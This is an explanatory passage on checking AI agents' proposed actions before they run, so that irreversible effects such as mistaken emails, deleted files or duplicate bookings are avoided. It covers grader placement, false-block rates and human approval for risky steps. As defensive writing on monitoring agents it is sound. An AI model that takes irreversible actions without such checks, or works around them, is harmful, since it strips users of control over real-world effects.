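A model that mistakenly writes 5x = 6x + 14 can correct the error with a little extra text, but an agent that emails the wrong person can't unsend the message. Fan and colleagues give mistaken emails and deleted files as examples of irreversible effects. To prevent them, the grader has to judge a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Judging the complete run is too late, and so is judging individual steps from the record afterwards.

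Best-of-N is also limited when an agent's actions have real effects. A model can safely write eight solutions to an equation and discard seven, but an agent that completes eight runs on a live system might book eight flights. A developer can avoid this by running the agent in a simulation or on a copy of the system. Otherwise, the agent can propose several next actions, as in *ToolPRMBench*, and carry out only the one the grader chooses.

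Checking every action can make an agent unusable. Suppose a grader wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions. If it checks all 15 actions in a run, about the length of a customer service task in τ²-Bench, it will interrupt 54% of harmless runs (1 − 0.95¹⁵). If only two of the actions are irreversible and it checks only those, it will interrupt about 10%. Searches and other actions that change nothing can usually be checked later.

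The best grader in *ToolPRMBench* still preferred the wrong action in about one case in five, so expensive or dangerous actions may also need a person's approval. Before an agent deletes a folder, a person or a grader can check that the user asked for the deletion and that the agent has selected the right folder, although neither can know yet whether the deletion will help with the task.
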